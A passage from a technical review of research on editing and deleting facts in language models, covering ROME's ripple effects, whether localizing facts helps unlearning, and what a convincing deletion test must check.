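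The *Case Study* on Mechanistic Validity, a website that assesses interpretability claims, proposes an alternative to the storage hypothesis. The MLP layers may be a bottleneck where the model processes the subject, so an edit there would disturb every fact about it. The damage to other facts fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the layer stores many facts about Prince in one value and the edit overwrites them together. In both cases, ROME changes something broader than one triple.

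If an edit changed only one answer, the model should usually give the old answer to related questions. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. The models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of these failures, and otherwise avoided answering or produced something wrong or irrelevant. These percentages may understate how often the old fact survives, because the old answer is correct for questions like the one about Prince's mother and so can't appear among the failures. Even so, the edits affected more than one answer, and their effects were much less consistent than they would be if the fact had simply changed.

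### Ripple effects in newer editors

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weaknesses when they compared ten editing methods in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. After editing with ROME, LLaMA3-8B gave the edited answer 96.3% of the time, but scored 53.8% on logical consequences, 37.3% on questions that needed a further step of reasoning, and 36.1% on other facts about the subject. The researchers made 839 edits in sequence, so some of the damage may have accumulated across edits. But they also gave every method the related facts to edit, which should have made the consequences easier to get right.

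Their own method raised the last three scores to 72.1%, 58.2% and 72.4%. It coordinates the edits to a fact and its neighbors so that they don't change the weights in conflicting ways. The higher scores show that the method edits better, but not that changing one stored fact changes what follows from it, because the method edits some of the consequences directly.

*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 facts about popular subjects, each edited separately so that damage doesn't accumulate. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME designed to protect existing knowledge, scored 100% on other names for the subject but 21% on logical consequences. All three methods scored zero on questions that refer to the subject indirectly. A likely reason is that a phrase like "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain Prince's name. If the model identifies the founder as Prince only after the edited layers,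 the edit has no effect.

Harder questions aren't always better tests of storage. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,924 questions that require combining several facts, such as where two films were both shot. The editing method MeLLo, which keeps edits in an external memory, scored 39.47% with GPT-4o mini and 3.83% with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. MeLLo doesn't change the weights, so these failures can't be due to editing the wrong part of the model. A failure on such questions is evidence about an edit only if the same model succeeds when the new fact is in its prompt.

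### Does the choice of location make deletion more robust?

Inserting a new answer requires only one place where an edit works, but deleting a fact means dealing with every place that can still produce it, including backups that causal tracing can miss.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different way of choosing where to edit a model makes unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) harder to undo. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with facts from CounterFact and facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. They looked for "fact lookup" layers, where the model adds information about the subject before later parts extract an answer.

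For athletes, these were the MLP layers over which a probe's accuracy at naming the sport rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such a probe, so the researchers first found the components that directly affect the answer's score, then the MLP layers with the largest effect through those components.

They fine-tuned only the chosen parts of the model to make it give a false answer, while training it to keep its other facts and general language ability. They did the same at locations chosen by causal tracing, at random locations and in the whole model. In the main results, the localized versions could all change the same number of parameters.

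In one task, researchers trained models on sentences to complete, to change which sport the models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They then tested the models on the same athletes with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the fact lookup layers carried over to this new format better than the other localized edits, by more than 40 percentage points.

To see whether the old facts would come back, they also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so any real recovery must come from information still in the model. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact lookup layers.

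The 63% is probably an overestimate of what the model still held. With only three sports, a model that had only learned to avoid its edited answers would often guess correctly. The retraining test was also informative in only one of the tasks. When the researchers changed every athlete in a sport, the facts were too easy to relearn, because the correct answer for half the basketball players is also the answer for the other half. With CounterFact, the model recovered almost none of the original facts, regardless of where the researchers had edited it.

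Probing gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still decode the original sport from early layers almost perfectly, but they did much worse after edits to the fact lookup layers. This result is less independent than the others, because the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the fact lookup layers.

Guo and colleagues conclude that localization can help, but that the method matters. They found that editing the locations that tracing identifies often works no better than changing the whole model, which is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues, who also tested tracing.

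### Deleting facts from known weights

None of those experiments could independently establish where the facts were. Later studies trained facts into weights the researchers had chosen in advance, which provides the further test in the fourth row of the first table.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, used questions and answers about fictitious authors. They trained a model on 90% of the data, then taught it the rest while changing only a random 10% of the output vectors in its MLP layers. Next they tried to remove those later facts by changing either the same vectors or another random 10%. They scored how well each attempt balanced forgetting those facts against keeping other knowledge.

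Knowing the right vectors didn't improve unlearning. With one common method on Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Across four methods, two models and two ways of scoring, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. Even when the researchers trained the MLP layers directly to reproduce the outputs of a model that had never seen the facts, the wrong vectors did about as well as the right ones.

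Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favorable conclusion about location. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal data about invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let the data about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept.

The researchers scored each unlearning method on how precisely it targeted the right weights. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right set shows more signs of the method's changes than one from outside it, so 0.5 means no targeting. The best existing method scored 0.515 when it removed email addresses from the smaller model. An "oracle" that could change only the right weights scored 0.915.

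They then fine-tuned the models on personal data about other people and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle's model leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's licenses it did no better than the best existing method, which had hardly targeted the right weights.

These results don't directly contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who didn't test what happens after retraining. But the oracle also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with. Its advantage could therefore come partly from the objective. Each of the three studies lacks something that another has:

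| Study | Researchers knew where the facts were | They tried the same objective elsewhere | They tested retraining | Did location help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fact lookup layers |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | Not in the main comparison | Yes | For email addresses, but not for numbers |

In the missing experiment, researchers would plant facts in known weights, use the same objective to unlearn them in those weights in one model and in an equally large random set in another, and then retrain both models. Even that would leave open whether ordinary training confines facts to a similar degree.

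### Knowing the location and choosing where to act

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, separates the question of where a fact is stored from the question of which parameters are better to change. Qian, Hong and colleagues also planted synthetic facts through known sets of parameters. A localization score identified the set that held the fact almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance), but that set was the better one to change for only 17 of 36 facts.

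Knowing the location seems no better than tossing a coin here because the same place gave the best results for almost every fact. For 35 of the 36 facts, that place was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra matrices added alongside the model's own weights. If the adapter was one of two options, about half the facts must have been planted in it, so it was the better place to intervene almost regardless of where the fact was. This resembles the finding that one "golden layer" suits most ROME edits.

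Qian and colleagues choose parameters by predicting what a given unlearning objective would do to them. In one experiment, two closely related objectives produced sets of the same size, but only about a quarter of each set appeared in the other (an overlap of 0.143, measured as shared members divided by all distinct members). Where a trained model stores a fact can't depend on which method someone later uses to delete it, so these sets are parameters to change for a given objective and shouldn't be described as places where the fact is stored.

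This is fairly good evidence that the storage site isn't always the best place to edit, at least for planted facts. Unlike the comparison by Hase and colleagues, it doesn't depend on whether causal tracing finds storage.

### What a deletion test has to cover

Suppose that a company has to remove a person's home address from a model, and that the model no longer completes "Her home address is". This shows that one prompt has stopped working. To claim that the address is gone, the company would need to test at least the following:

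- **Wordings and names.** The address should not appear when the question is reworded, uses a nickname or reaches the person through an employer or relative. It should also be impossible to get from the address to the person, since models can learn the two directions separately.
- **Formats.** The model should do no better than chance when it has to pick the address from a list or judge whether a proposed address is right. These tests should allow it to reason first, because Elhelo and colleagues found that reasoning recovers much of what removing one format's components takes away.
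- **Later training.** The address should not return after the model is trained on *other* people's addresses. Training on the deleted address itself would teach it again, so its return would prove little.
- **Other knowledge.** The model should still answer questions about the person's public work and about other people. An edit can pass every other test by making the model useless on the subject.

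Researchers who delete an address from a model should compare the result with a model that never saw the address, since even that model might guess the city. Retraining a large model without the data is usually too expensive, but researchers can do it with small models or planted facts to check whether their deletion tests work.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that tests of behavior alone are too limited and should be supplemented by inspecting the parameters. But it is hard to know which parameters to inspect. Boglioni and colleagues point out that if one attribution method defines where a fact is, scoring another method against it measures only whether the two agree. Nobody has an independent record of which weights hold an address learned in ordinary training. So if the suspected weights are unchanged after unlearning,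 that is a reason to try harder to recover the address, but it doesn't prove that the model still has it.
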